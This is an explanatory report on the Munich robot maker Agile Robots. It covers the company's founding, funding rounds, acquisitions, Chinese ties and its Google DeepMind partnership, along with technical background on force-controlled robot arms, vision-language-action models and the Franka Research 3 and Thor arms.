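# Agile Robots: company history and the robots behind its Google DeepMind partnership

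## Agile Robots in brief, and how a robot arm senses force

Agile Robots SE is a robot manufacturer based in Munich. Zhaopeng Chen and Peter Meusel, two researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), founded it in 2018 with eight colleagues, and Chen is still its chief executive. Agile Robots says the group makes robot arms, driverless factory vehicles and a humanoid called Agile ONE, and has production sites in Germany, China and India. It also owns Franka Robotics, whose arms are common in research laboratories. In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B* that the company expected to build about 2,000 humanoids in 2026 and was testing its latest systems with manufacturers, including Audi.

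On 24 March 2026, Agile Robots and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a research partnership to combine DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models with Agile Robots' hardware, starting with industrial tasks. Agile Robots (2026) did not name a particular robot in the announcement.

### Reading an arm's specification

Makers describe a robot arm partly by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent movements it can make. DLR's *LWR III*, a light-weight arm that the agency first showed to the public in 2003, has seven, one for each powered joint. Six are enough to put a tool at any position and angle within range. The seventh lets the elbow swing out of the way while the tool stays where it is.

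Payload is the heaviest load the maker rates the arm to carry, including the tool. The LWR III could lift 14 kg, its own weight. The Franka Research 3, a current arm from Agile Robots' subsidiary Franka Robotics, weighs about 17.8 kg and carries 3 kg, according to the subsidiary's *Datenblatt Franka Research 3* (2025). A 0.7 kg gripper would leave 2.3 kg for the part. Reach is the distance from the base to the farthest point where the arm can work. It is 936 mm for the LWR III and 855 mm for the Franka Research 3.

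A robot arm's speed can be given in degrees per second at a joint or metres per second at the tool. A joint of the LWR III turns at up to 120 degrees a second, which moves the tool at roughly 2 m/s when the arm is stretched out to its full 936 mm. *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) gives the same top tool speed for Franka Robotics' arm.

Repeatability is how closely an arm returns to the same taught position each time. Franka Robotics gives a figure better than ±0.1 mm. This figure applies only to the arm. If a tray of parts has shifted by a millimetre since somebody taught the position, even a very repeatable arm will miss by a millimetre every time.

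### Position control and force control

The usual way to run an arm is position control. A program supplies a target angle for every joint at every instant, and a sensor in each joint measures the actual angle. The controller subtracts one from the other and drives the motor in proportion to the gap, with a second term to damp the motion:

motor effort = K_p × (target angle − actual angle) + K_d × (target speed − actual speed)

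Then it repeats this very quickly; DLR ran the joint loop of the LWR III at 3,000 cycles a second. This works well in free air. But when something solid is in the way, the gap cannot close, so the motor keeps pushing, and the formula has no term for how hard. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 methods by which robots learn tasks that involve touch, and found that many still rely on position control underneath, since nearly every robot offers it.

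Force control means steering a robot by how hard it pushes as well as by where it is. In many arms that begins with measuring the contact force. A joint torque sensor measures the twisting load on a joint, and an arm with one in every joint, such as the Franka Research 3, can arrive at the force on its tool in four steps:

1. The sensors measure the load on all the joints.
2. The controller calculates, from the masses of the arm and its present motion, what those loads would be if nothing were touching it.
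3. It subtracts the calculated loads from the measured ones. Whatever remains comes from contact.
4. It converts the remainder into a force at the tool, using the geometry of the arm at that moment.

For a single joint, the last step is the lever rule. A 10 N push at right angles to the arm, on a tool half a metre from the joint, adds 5 newton-metres (N·m) of torque.

The alternative is a force sensor at the wrist. It needs no model of the arm, and an engineer can bolt one onto most existing robots. But it registers only loads that pass through the wrist, so it can't detect the robot's elbow pressing against somebody's shoulder. Joint sensors detect contact anywhere along the arm, but the maker has to build them in from the start. Shan and colleagues note in their survey that the weak point of joint sensors is step 2, because an error in the model of the arm shows up as a force that isn't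 there. This happens, for instance, when nobody has entered the weight of a new gripper.

Engineers account for force in a robot arm's control in several ways. Hybrid control regulates force in some directions and position in others. To wipe a whiteboard, for example, the arm presses into the board with constant force while following a path along it. Admittance control keeps the position controller and shifts its target whenever the measured force rises, which suits an ordinary arm with a wrist sensor. Impedance control, the most common method of compliant control in the survey, makes the arm behave as if a spring joined its tool to the target point. It works by commanding joint torques, so it can do without a force measurement, but it needs an arm that accepts torque commands.

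### The spring law

At rest, the spring in impedance control follows the school formula:

force = stiffness × position error

Position error here is the distance between the tool's target position and its actual position. The programmer sets the stiffness, in newtons per metre (N/m). During motion, the full law adds terms for damping and inertia.

Suppose a part is 1 mm out of place, so the tool touches it 1 mm before reaching its target position. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the force is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 N, about the weight of a small apple. A very rigid arm under position control might behave more like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000,000 N/m. The same 1 mm error would then produce, in principle, a force of 1,000 N, about the weight of a 100 kg mass.

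In practice, the force usually stops rising when the part shifts, the gripper flexes, or the motors reach their limit, though a plastic connector housing may well break before any of that happens. The strongest joints of the Franka Research 3 produce at most 87 N·m of torque, which gives about 100 N at the tool when the arm is fully extended. The arm can push harder when folded because the levers are shorter.

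Real stiffness settings are at the soft end. Franka Robotics lets users set the stiffness anywhere from 10 to 3,000 N/m. *Ergodic Exploration using Tensor Train* (2021), a paper on robotic insertion, describes a gear-insertion test on an earlier Franka arm at 500 N/m, or half a newton for each millimetre of position error.

The softer the arm, the further a given force moves it off target, because the deviation equals force divided by stiffness. If the arm's model omits half a kilogram of tool weight, the resulting force of about 5 N pulls the tool 5 mm off target at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. Friction causes similar errors. *TiPToP* (2026), a paper on a robot planning system, reports position errors of typically up to 5 mm at high speed on a Franka Research 3 under impedance control. That is fifty times the 0.1 mm repeatability on the data sheet. The two figures measure different things,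 but a buyer who needs both a light touch and 0.1 mm precision may not get them from a single setting.

Plugging in connectors is one task that makes this drawback worth accepting. The gap between a plug and its socket is generally smaller than the uncertainty about where the two are, so *Fast Skill Learning for Variable Compliance Robotic Assembly* (2019) rules out position control alone for tight insertions. The arm has to correct the last fraction of a millimetre by touch. It helps to make the spring soft sideways and firm along the direction of insertion, so that the edge of the hole can push the peg into line. In the experiments in *Imitating Human Search Strategies for Assembly* (2018), a peg without that sideways give was more likely to slide past the hole than to drop in.

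*Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general-purpose AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could control a Rokae arm to plug in 15 types of connector, ten times each. It succeeded in 136 of 150 attempts, with peak forces of around 20 N. The model took seconds to make each decision, but contact can change within tens of milliseconds, so a faster controller handled the pushing. That controller split each movement into small increments, dropped any that would have added load beyond a set limit, and tracked the rest as if through a soft spring. The method was slow, averaging more than six minutes per successful insertion, with about nine tenths of that time spent on the model's thinking and looking.

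A stiff arm that hits a person's hand keeps moving towards its target, whereas a compliant arm yields. Shan and colleagues warn in their survey that the forces from a stiff arm can be dangerous with industrial-sized machines. Force control alone does not make an arm safe, though, because badly chosen settings can still produce large forces, and the spring law does not account for the impact of an arm that is already moving when it hits.

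### What a vision-language-action model does

The Gemini Robotics family includes vision-language-action models, which are AI models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the first version, which outputs actions in chunks, or short runs of consecutive movement commands. Most of the model ran in a data centre and a smaller part on the robot's computer, with a delay of about 250 milliseconds between image and commands. The robot still received 50 commands a second because each chunk held several. At that rate, covering the delay alone takes about a dozen commands.

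*CLIFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning a version of the model that runs on the robot itself, describes in more detail the data that the model and a humanoid exchange. The model receives two images from cameras in the head, along with the robot's posture, including the positions of its upper-body joints. It returns target angles for the arms and hands, plus a walking velocity and a heading that a separate controller turns into leg movements. Each chunk of commands covers 1.6 seconds, and the robot finishes it before the model plans again. A hand moving slowly, at 10 cm a second, travels 16 cm in that time.

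Neither paper lists contact force among the model's inputs. If a plug jams in the middle of a chunk, the lower-level controller has to respond, and the arm maker is responsible for the quality of that controller and its sensors. The Gemini Robotics team wrote that models of this kind need to be connected to lower-level controllers that avoid collisions and keep contact forces within limits.

A model's output also depends on the embodiment, the robot body it controls. A command of 30 degrees for the fourth joint may bend the elbow of one arm and turn the wrist of another. Cameras are mounted in different places, and instructions meant for five fingers don't work on a gripper with two. The model learns the connection between picture and command from examples, mainly recordings of teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot at a distance. For the first Gemini Robotics model, DeepMind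 spent 12 months recording thousands of hours on a fleet of two-armed ALOHA 2 research robots. There is no equivalent of the internet's text for training robots. Bettina Schön-Behanzin, a vice president of Agile Robots, said in *The hand must become intelligent* (Lüber, 2026) that developers have to generate such data deliberately, from simulations, working robots and videos of people.

The model therefore needs fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data from the new robot. Training on several kinds of robot at once reduces how much fine-tuning a new task requires. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a single model trained on data from an ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid controlled all three, and it managed some tasks on one robot that only another had practised. Models trained on only one robot did poorly on that test. In July 2026, Parada reported in *Gemini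 Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that DeepMind's newest on-device model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. She did not give the adapted robots' success rate, which is the first figure a factory would need.

### Kinds of evidence

Company statements are the most plentiful source on Agile Robots and often the only one. They are good evidence of what the company has publicly committed to, but their figures are harder to use. In the March announcement, Chen cites "over 20,000 robotics solutions" without defining the term, so a solution could be one arm or an entire production line.

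Data sheets are more exact, and customers will complain if a maker prints a false payload. But each number holds only under stated conditions. Franka Robotics, for example, specifies its arm's repeatability within a cube 0.4 m on a side, which is much smaller than the space the arm can reach. A data sheet also describes the arm alone, while a job's success also depends on the gripper, software and workpiece.

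Filings, such as the annual accounts that German companies must publish, carry legal weight, and auditors check those of larger companies. They appear late, often about a year after the events. They cover revenue, debts and ownership, but a balance sheet doesn't show how many robots are in use.

Ciupek (2026), in *Wende bei humanoiden Robotern*, visited Agile Robots for the German engineering weekly *VDI nachrichten* and came away with a different picture from the common one of a latecomer to humanoids. However, visitors see what the host shows them, and the company supplied the article's photograph of humanoid assembly. Reporters who work from a press release can also add to it by accident. *Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid* (Wessling and Demaitre, 2026) mentions a humanoid in its headline, although the announcement two days earlier did not mention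 one.

Research papers are the best source on performance because they usually give the task, the number of attempts and the failures. However, many are written by the people who built the system being tested, and the tasks are mostly short and done on a laboratory bench. Ten attempts per connector is a respectable number in this field, but it is too few to distinguish a robot that fails once in a hundred times from one that fails once in a thousand. That difference could determine whether a factory keeps the robot on its production line.

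## Company history: founding, investors and acquisitions

### From a robot hand to a company

Agile Robots grew out of research on artificial hands, much of it joint work between Germany and China. Zhaopeng Chen earned his first degree at the robotics institute of the Harbin Institute of Technology. His teacher there was Liu Hong, a leading figure in Chinese space robotics, according to *566亿人形机器人独角兽诞生！曝软银、英伟达投了哈工大学霸* (2026) from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西. Chen then moved to Bavaria for a doctorate at DLR.

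The two institutes built hands together. Sacra, which sells research on private companies, traces Agile Robots' current five-fingered hand to the DLR/HIT Hand II, a joint design published in 2008 (HIT is the Harbin institute). Agile Robots credits Chen with developing a much-praised humanoid hand at DLR, while HSG's *Founder Spotlight*, an interview with Chen, describes him as a member of the team that developed it. The second version is safer, because such a hand combines mechanics, electronics and control software and seldom has a single inventor. HSG, a venture capital firm formerly called Sequoia Capital China, is one of Chen's investors. Its interview is friendly, but it gives a fairly full account of the early years in his own words.

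The hand led Chen to set up a first company, Wessling Robotics, with Peter Meusel. Chen also became deputy director of DLR's Modular Dexterous Robotics Laboratory and worked for years on robots for space. He told HSG that he had started to wonder when this technology would change everyday life on Earth. The robotics industry was still tiny compared with the car and smartphone industries, and he thought one big reason was that most robots lacked real intelligence.

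Sources differ on whether Agile Robots was founded in 2017 or 2018. DLR's *Agile Robots*, the agency's entry on the spin-off, gives 2017. The company gives 2018, and Chen told HSG that he and his colleagues decided to leave "around 2018". Both years could be right, since founders often agree to start a company some months before they register it or hire anyone. Startup Map Cologne's *Agile Robots*, a database entry, gives the founding location as Gilching, a town close to DLR's site at Oberpfaffenhofen, and the company's number in the Munich commercial register as HRB 241039. The first entry under that number would show when the company was registered.

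The company's first robot, the seven-jointed Diana 7 arm, appeared in 2019, and customers used it to install components in smartphones, tablets and PCs. Agile Robots opened its first factory, in China, that year. Much of what it learned about production came from Foxconn, the Taiwanese group that assembles iPhones. Chen told HSG that engineers from Germany lived on Foxconn's campus for a time and spent long hours on the shop floor, studying where the robots fell short of people. He concluded that an impressive demonstration is far from a product that works in a factory.

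### The first backers and the SoftBank round

Young companies usually raise money by selling new shares in rounds, labelled Series A, Series B and so on. C Ventures, the Hong Kong fund of the businessman Adrian Cheng, led the Series A at Agile Robots with an eight-digit sum in US dollars, according to Content Engine's *Series A funding round led by Adrian Cheng’s C Ventures provide 8-digit*. Startup Map Cologne puts the sum at $10 million and also lists a seed round and a Series B, without amounts. Sacra also reports a round of more than $130 million in 2020.

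DLR's entry lists five venture backers: C Ventures, GL Ventures, Hillhouse Capital, Linear Venture Capital and Sequoia Capital China. All five are Chinese or from Hong Kong. The list doesn't include SoftBank, so it probably dates from before September 2021. Chen told HSG that in the early days German suppliers doubted that a small, unknown company would ever order in volume, but their attitude changed once they had looked up its investors.

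The Japanese technology investor SoftBank first invested in September 2021, when its Vision Fund 2 led a $220 million Series C that valued Agile Robots at more than $1 billion, as Euronews reported at the time. The other financial investors were Abu Dhabi Royal Group, Hillhouse Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Linear Capital. The industrial investors were the phone maker Xiaomi, Foxconn Industrial Internet, and Midas, a firm founded by former Foxconn executives.

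From the amount and the valuation one can work out roughly how much of the company changed hands. If the valuation includes the new money (investors call this "post-money"), then:

share sold = new money ÷ valuation after the round

The Information, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the company would be worth about $1 billion after the new investment. At that valuation, the Series C investors together received about 22% of the company for their $220 million. Their individual stakes are not public.

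Foxconn Industrial Internet invested another $30 million in April 2022, its second strategic investment according to Silicon Canals. Startup Map Cologne again lists the valuation as $1.0 billion, so the new stake was about 3%. Foxconn is also one of Agile Robots' best-known customers, which makes its investment a little harder to interpret. It may have bought shares to secure a supplier as well as for profit, and owning them gives it reasons to place orders that other buyers don't have.

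Later in 2022, after SoftBank reported a record quarterly loss of 23 billion euros, *Softbank with heavy losses*, a post on the German robotics association's MRK-Blog, asked whether Agile Robots was still a "unicorn", a start-up worth at least $1 billion. The question stayed open until the company published a new valuation in November 2026.

### From 2022 to the Series F

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank was in early talks to invest more than $300 million in a new Agile Robots funding round of around $800 million. The Next Web's *SoftBank is reportedly in early talks to back an $800m Agile Robots* relayed the report and warned that the terms could still change. On 12 November, Agile Robots announced a smaller round, a Series F of $500 million led by SoftBank at a valuation of $8.5 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia, the Japanese industrial group Hitachi and the investment firm T.Capital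 also took part.

Nobody involved has explained why the sum was $300 million lower. Demand may have been weaker than the company hoped, or the existing owners may have preferred to sell fewer shares. Part of the money could also have come in separately. The talks in June were at an early stage, so the difference is weak evidence for any of these explanations. SoftBank's plans had also changed in the meantime. Stanciuc reports that Chinese regulators had blocked its $5.4 billion purchase of the Swiss group ABB's robotics business, which left SoftBank with money for other robotics investments.

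The $8.5 billion valuation is post-money, according to the Chinese version of the company's announcement, published in 新浪科技's *思灵机器人Agile Robots完成5亿美元F轮融资* (2026). So the new investors paid $500 million for about 5.9% of the company, and the valuation applies the price of that stake to all the shares. Investors in late rounds often negotiate protections that ordinary shareholders lack, such as getting their money back first in a sale. When they do, the valuation overstates what the other shares are worth. Agile Robots has not published the terms.

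Agile Robots' valuation rose about eight and a half times between 2021 and 2026. An early shareholder gained less than that because part of the increase came from the large amount of cash that new investors put in, for which they received new shares. Stanciuc says the company now claims to be the most valuable privately held robotics company in Europe, ahead of its German rival Neura Robotics, which reached a valuation of roughly $7 billion in June.

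The harder puzzle is how much cash came in before the Series F. The company puts the total since its founding at about $2 billion, a figure that the German news agency dpa repeated in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbewertung*. The rounds with published amounts fall a long way short:

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2020 | Series A | about $10 million | C Ventures | unknown |
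| 2020 | Round before the Series C | more than $130 million | unknown | unknown |
| September 2021 | Series C | $220 million | SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | about $1 billion |
| April 2022 | Follow-on investment | $30 million | Foxconn Industrial Internet | about $1 billion |
| November 2026 | Series F | $500 million | SoftBank | $8.5 billion |

The first four rows total roughly $390 million. Sacra estimates $270 million to $380 million for all rounds before 2026, depending on the source, and Startup Map Cologne lists €236 million. Subtracting $500 million from the company's $2 billion figure leaves $1.5 billion. That is about $1.1 billion more than the four rows' total, and no published round accounts for the difference.

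The round letters also suggest a gap in the funding record, because a Series F should follow a Series D and a Series E, and neither appears in Sacra's funding history or among the rounds in Startup Map Cologne. The simplest explanation is that Agile Robots closed both between 2022 and 2026 without announcing them. Private companies are allowed to do that, though it is unusual for one that announced $30 million from Foxconn not to announce a sum more than thirty times as large. The total might also include bank loans, or money that outside investors put into subsidiaries. Even if the $300 million missing from the June figure arrived as a separate payment, about $800 million would remain unexplained.

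The company had uses for the money. It spent about €83 million on research and development in 2024, according to Sacra, and was buying other companies throughout this period. But the dates, investors and prices of the middle rounds are unknown, so it is unclear how the company's valuation rose from $1 billion in 2022 to $8.5 billion. The $2 billion figure still comes only from the company.

### Five acquisitions

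Part of Agile Robots' present range came from acquisitions. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the company acquired or took control of five German businesses.

BMW founded idealworks in November 2020 to develop autonomous mobile robots, driverless vehicles that find their own way through a factory. Idealworks' main product is the iw.hub, and it also sells AnyFleet, a software platform for managing vehicles from several makers at once. Agile Robots became the majority shareholder by investing in idealworks through a Series A round, as Ullrich announced for BMW in *idealworks*. SP-Edge's *Agile Robots* dates this to October 2023. In such a round, the money normally goes into the company itself and the earlier owner keeps a smaller share. BMW remained a shareholder and one of the largest customers, with more than 600 iw.hubs already at work in its own logistics. The two sides agreed to keep the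 terms secret, so neither the price nor the exact size of the majority is public.

Acquiring idealworks gave Agile Robots a way into car factories. A robot arm maker that wants to sell to BMW normally has to persuade the engineers of each production line, but idealworks already had vehicles running in BMW's plants and a contract to maintain them. The group could also mount its arms on these vehicles.

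In the same year, Agile Robots also acquired a majority stake in BÄR Automation, based in Gemmingen in south-western Germany. BÄR builds special-purpose machinery and automated guided vehicles for large manufacturers, mainly carmakers. The company's own history does not include the seller or the price. BÄR brought customers, a German factory and the ability to design the whole station around a robot, including conveyors, clamps and fixtures, which robot makers often lack.

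Agile Robots gained recognition among researchers at a low price by buying Franka Emika, the insolvent Munich company that made the force-sensing Panda arm. According to SP-Edge, it bought the company in November 2023 for a little over €30 million and kept its 100 employees. Sacra also gives a price of about €30 million, enough to buy roughly 800 to 1,100 Panda arms at the $30,000 to $40,000 that laboratories used to pay for one. The business now trades as Franka Robotics, and the Franka Research 3 is the Panda's successor.

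The purchase also mattered for AI because it gave Agile Robots an arm that AI laboratories, including Google DeepMind, already knew how to use. Franka arms appear in Open X-Embodiment and DROID, two large collections of robot recordings that researchers use to train vision-language-action models. Sacra argues that "every" such model trained on Franka data is trained on Agile Robots' hardware, which creates a loop that the company can exploit. The point about hardware is true, but it is little evidence of an advantage, because competitors can use the recordings too and most of them date from before the takeover.

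The fourth acquisition, in 2025, was small and unlike the earlier ones. Agile Robots bought audEERING, another Munich company, which develops software that analyses the human voice. Agile Robots describes the deal as a step towards closing the gap between people and machines. A robot that takes spoken instructions needs speech recognition, but general AI models had become good at that by 2025, so it is less clear what Agile Robots could get only from audEERING.

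The largest of the five by headcount was thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering, which the industrial group thyssenkrupp sold to Agile Robots around the end of 2025, shortly after Agile Robots unveiled its humanoid. The unit plans and builds complete production lines, mostly for carmakers. According to Munich Startup, it added about 650 employees and ten sites to a group that then had some 2,500 employees. The parties did not disclose the price, and the unit would take the name Krause Automation, after the 1950 firm it grew out of, according to asiabits, a newsletter on Asian business. Agile Robots wants to expand the unit's work beyond cars into electronics, medical technology and logistics.

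Krause changes the kind of company Agile Robots is. Sacra puts the unit's revenue in the hundreds of millions of euros and warns that the group's 2026 forecast depends heavily on including it. Five days after the Series F, the headline of an analysis by the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, *思灵人形机器人完成 5 亿美元融资背后，真正产生收入的业务却是产线自动化？*, raised the same doubt, that investors had paid for a humanoid while the income came from automating production lines. The two businesses do not necessarily conflict, since a company that builds production lines can put its own humanoid on them and knows which jobs are still done by hand. But a production-line business grows by hiring engineers for each project, and investors usually value its revenue much less than revenue from series-produced robots.

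Much of Agile Robots' growth since 2023 has come from acquisitions. A comparison of its size in 2022 and 2026 therefore needs to subtract what idealworks, BÄR, Franka and Krause had already built before they joined.

### The Chinese connection

When SoftBank invested in 2021, Euronews called Agile Robots a "German-Chinese startup" with dual headquarters in Munich and Beijing, and The Information called it Chinese-German. The company now describes itself as a German company with its headquarters in Munich and regional headquarters in Beijing, Palo Alto and Bangalore, though 智东西 still described it as having two headquarters in November 2026.

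Agile Robots has production and research in Beijing, according to its list of sites. It also has factories in Kunshan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou, and offices in Changsha, Chongqing and Harbin. The company began production in China in 2019, near its electronics customers, but most of its recent factories are elsewhere. Its first German factory opened in Kaufbeuren in 2022, followed by one in Chennai, India, in 2024 and a plant for humanoids in Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, early in 2026.

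People have worried about this connection for at least two reasons. In 2021 they worried about how Beijing treated investors. Chinese authorities were cracking down on technology companies, and SoftBank had lost heavily on two of them, the ride-hailing firm Didi and the trucking platform Full Truck Alliance. The Information presented the Agile Robots deal as a sign that SoftBank still saw opportunities in China despite the risk.

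The German worry is about losing technology, and its reference point is KUKA, the Augsburg robot manufacturer that the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought in 2016 for about €4.5 billion. Xpert.Digital, a German consultancy's blog, argues that development work has since drifted to Midea's home city of Foshan, and that know-how moves with the capital over time. On this view, any robot maker should be assessed by who owns it.

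In June 2025, when Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, helped open the new headquarters in Munich, the company spoke of products "Made in Bavaria". Wolfenstein (2025), in *Agile Robots on an expansion course*, quotes Chen as saying that the company's roots are in Germany, that its largest investor is Japanese, and that Chinese investors hold "only a single-digit percentage stake". The company added that SoftBank, Foxconn and the founders together hold the majority. Sacra repeats the single-digit figure but gives no source, so it offers little independent confirmation.

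No public document confirms the shares. An ordinary German private company, a GmbH, must file a list of its shareholders in the public commercial register. Agile Robots was an AG and is now an SE, two forms of stock corporation that do not file such a list. Outsiders can still check Chen's statement against the known funding rounds.

The claim that the founders, SoftBank and Foxconn together hold more than half of Agile Robots is plausible. SoftBank and Foxconn can have received at most about a quarter of the company in the 2021 and 2022 rounds, even if they bought every share on offer. The founders would therefore need to hold at least another quarter, unless SoftBank or Foxconn bought more in unannounced rounds. Founders often still own that much after a few rounds.

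The single-digit figure is harder to reach. Before the Series C, the company was worth about $780 million, the $1 billion valuation less the new money. If it was worth no more than that in 2020, the $130 million raised that year bought at least a sixth of the company, which the Series C then diluted to about 13%. The named backers at that stage were nearly all Chinese funds, along with an Abu Dhabi investor. If the Chinese funds supplied most of the $130 million, they would have held more than a single-digit share in 2021, even without counting their earlier shares or the Chinese investors in the Series C.

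Chen's statement could still be true. He was speaking in 2025, and if unannounced rounds had brought in most of the missing $1.1 billion by then, they would have diluted every older stake. Dilution of about a quarter would bring 13% below 10%. Early investors may also have sold shares. Whether he was right also depends on which investors count as Chinese. Foxconn is the largest disputed case. Agile Robots calls it Taiwanese, which is right for the parent group, but the investor was its subsidiary Foxconn Industrial Internet, which Silicon Canals describes as a Chinese company. Niggehoff (2021), in *Agile Robots becomes a unicorn*, wrote that several Chinese industrial giants invested in the Series C, and the industrial investors he listed were Xiaomi and Foxconn. Venture funds are also hard to classify, since a fund with managers in Beijing may be investing the money of American universities.

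If Chen's figure is right, the comparison with KUKA is weak. Midea bought control of KUKA and could decide where its engineers worked, a power that investors with less than 10% of Agile Robots would not have. But whoever holds the shares, research in Beijing and production in four Chinese cities expose the company to Chinese law and industrial policy, and to trade restrictions from either side. Chen has acknowledged this dependence, telling HSG that the company's success came from combining German precision engineering with "the scale and speed of the Chinese robotics market".

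Accounts of the company's national origin differ. asiabits described the thyssenkrupp deal as classic German engineering joining robotics and AI "from China", while Chen, announcing the same deal, promised the next industrial revolution "from Germany". Each description is incomplete, because the founding team came from a German public laboratory and the early capital and first factory were Chinese.

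### The United States and a stock listing

Agile Robots plans to spend much of the Series F money in the United States, where it has had little more than its regional headquarters in Palo Alto. The group has some experience there, as Idealworks had completed its first American customer projects by 2023. *Agile Robots raises $500M funding led by SoftBank at $8.5B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) also lists hiring among the purposes of the funding, and dpa mentions new industrial applications and more production in Bavaria.

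America is also where concerns about ownership could hurt the company most. Sacra names tighter screening of foreign investment in the European Union and the United States as a risk for Agile Robots, and points to its Chinese operations and Chinese-born founder. The operations are the substantial concern, because a founder's birthplace doesn't show who controls a company, although it may still attract political attention. Having SoftBank, Hitachi and Nvidia as shareholders probably helps with American customers, much as the early investors helped with German suppliers.

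According to Stanciuc, Chen told the *New York Times* that the new funding puts Agile Robots in a stronger position to consider going public. He did not give a date or name an exchange. To list, the company would have to publish a prospectus that names its major shareholders and their stakes and accounts for its recent share issues, which would show where the unexplained $1.1 billion came from.

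## The arms: Franka Research 3 and the Thor series

The Robot Report's article on the DeepMind agreement listed the FR3, the Diana 7 and the Thor series among Agile Robots' existing products. The FR3, or Franka Research 3, is a light laboratory arm that Agile Robots gained by buying Franka Emika. It senses force and accepts commands from a researcher's own software. The Thor series is a range of five factory arms under Agile Robots' own name. They differ mainly in how much they lift and how far they reach, and most are ordinary position-controlled arms.

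The figures below come from the July 2026 edition of Franka Robotics' data sheet, *Franka Research 3*, and Agile Robots' March 2026 brochure, *Thor series*.

| Arm | Joints | Payload | Reach | Repeatability | Top tool speed | Weight | Joint torque sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Research 3 | 7 | 3 kg | 855 mm | ±0.1 mm | 2.0 m/s | 18.3 kg | in all 7 joints |
| Thor 3 | 6 | 3 kg | 600 mm | ±0.03 mm | 1.8 m/s | 14 kg | none listed |
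| Thor 7 | 6 | 7 kg | 900 mm | ±0.03 mm | 3.1 m/s | 32 kg | none listed |
| Thor 7 Pro | 6 | 7 kg | 900 mm | ±0.03 mm | 2.5 m/s | 38 kg | yes |
| Thor 12 | 6 | 12 kg | 1,300 mm | ±0.05 mm | 3.7 m/s | 35 kg | none listed |
| Thor 20 | 6 | 20 kg | 1,700 mm | ±0.1 mm | 2.8 m/s | 72 kg | none listed |

The FR3 is heavy for what it lifts. The Thor 3 carries the same 3 kg and weighs 4 kg less, though it has a shorter reach. The Thor 12 carries four times as much as the FR3 at about twice the weight. The FR3's seventh joint and torque sensors probably account for part of its extra weight. Within the Thor series, the 7 Pro has the same payload and reach as the Thor 7 but is 6 kg heavier and about a fifth slower.

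### Franka Research 3

Each joint of the FR3 has a torque sensor on the link side, between the gearbox and the next piece of the arm. An arm without such sensors can estimate the load on a joint from the electric current in the motor. But the motor also has to overcome friction in its gears, and that friction can easily mask a light touch at the tool. A link-side sensor measures torque after the gears, so its reading excludes most of their friction.

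Researchers usually run the arm through the Franka Control Interface, which exchanges data with an outside computer 1,000 times a second. According to the arm's brochure, Franka Robotics' *Franka Research 3* (2025), the computer receives the position, speed and torque reading of each joint and an estimate of any outside force on the arm in each exchange. It sends back a command that sets joint torques, joint positions, joint speeds, a tool position or a tool speed. Franka Robotics also supplies the model of the arm's masses and geometry that a program needs to turn torque readings into a contact force.

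Torque commands are the most direct way to control the arm. The arm's controller adds the torque needed to hold the arm up and cancel friction, so a program that commands zero torque at all seven joints leaves the arm floating, and a person can move it by hand. Guiding it takes about 2.5 N of force according to the data sheet, roughly the weight of a full coffee cup.

The FR3 can receive a thousand commands a second, but it probably can't regulate force that fast. Franka Emika's *Panda* (2019) lists a force-control bandwidth of 10 Hz for the Panda, the FR3's predecessor. If a program commands a force that rises and falls ten times a second, the Panda produces only about 70% of the intended swing, and less at higher rates. The FR3's data sheet omits this figure, but the two arms are similar enough that the FR3 is unlikely to be a hundred times faster.

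Torque sensors can drift over the years. The brochure lists on-site recalibration among the recent upgrades, so a laboratory no longer has to rely on the factory calibration for the life of the arm.

Like DLR's LWR III, the FR3 has a seventh joint, so its elbow can move while the tool stays still. A six-joint arm such as a Thor can generally hold its tool at a given position and angle in only a few postures. If a clamp or shelf blocks all of them, someone has to move the obstacle. KUKA, which sold an earlier seven-joint arm, the LWR 4+, advertised the extra joint as a way to choose a posture that suits the process. For example, an engineer can use it to keep the joints away from their limits.

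This freedom complicates the programming. A target for the tool does not determine where the elbow goes, so the control software has to set that too. Two laboratories with different software may get different elbow positions from the same command, which makes their data harder to pool.

### Why research datasets use Franka arms

Franka Emika's arm came out in 2017. *The Franka Emika Robot*, a survey by its developers, calls it a reference platform for robotics research. According to the FR3's brochure, nearly 1,400 publications in 2024 featured Franka robots. Franka Robotics does not explain how it counted them, and many of the arms will have been older Pandas.

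Torque control attracted some of these users. *FMB* (2024), a benchmark in which a robot grasps, turns and inserts parts, used a Panda partly because its torque interface suits tasks with a lot of contact. The dataset includes 2,700 demonstrations of the complete task with a single part, with recordings of the force at the robot's hand.

DROID, a dataset that laboratories in North America, Asia and Europe collected together over 12 months, used the Panda for more practical reasons. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) wrote in *DROID* that they chose the arm because it was reliable, relatively affordable and already widely used by researchers, and because most of the participating institutions had one. They did not list force sensing as a reason.

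They built 18 copies of the same setup at 13 institutions. Each had a Panda with a two-fingered gripper on a wheeled, height-adjustable desk, two cameras beside the arm and one on its wrist. An operator moved the arm with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset. After about 20 minutes, the operator usually wheeled the desk to a new place, such as another corner of a kitchen. They collected 76,000 successful recordings in 564 settings, totaling 350 hours, or about 17 seconds per recording. The dataset also includes about 16,000 failures.

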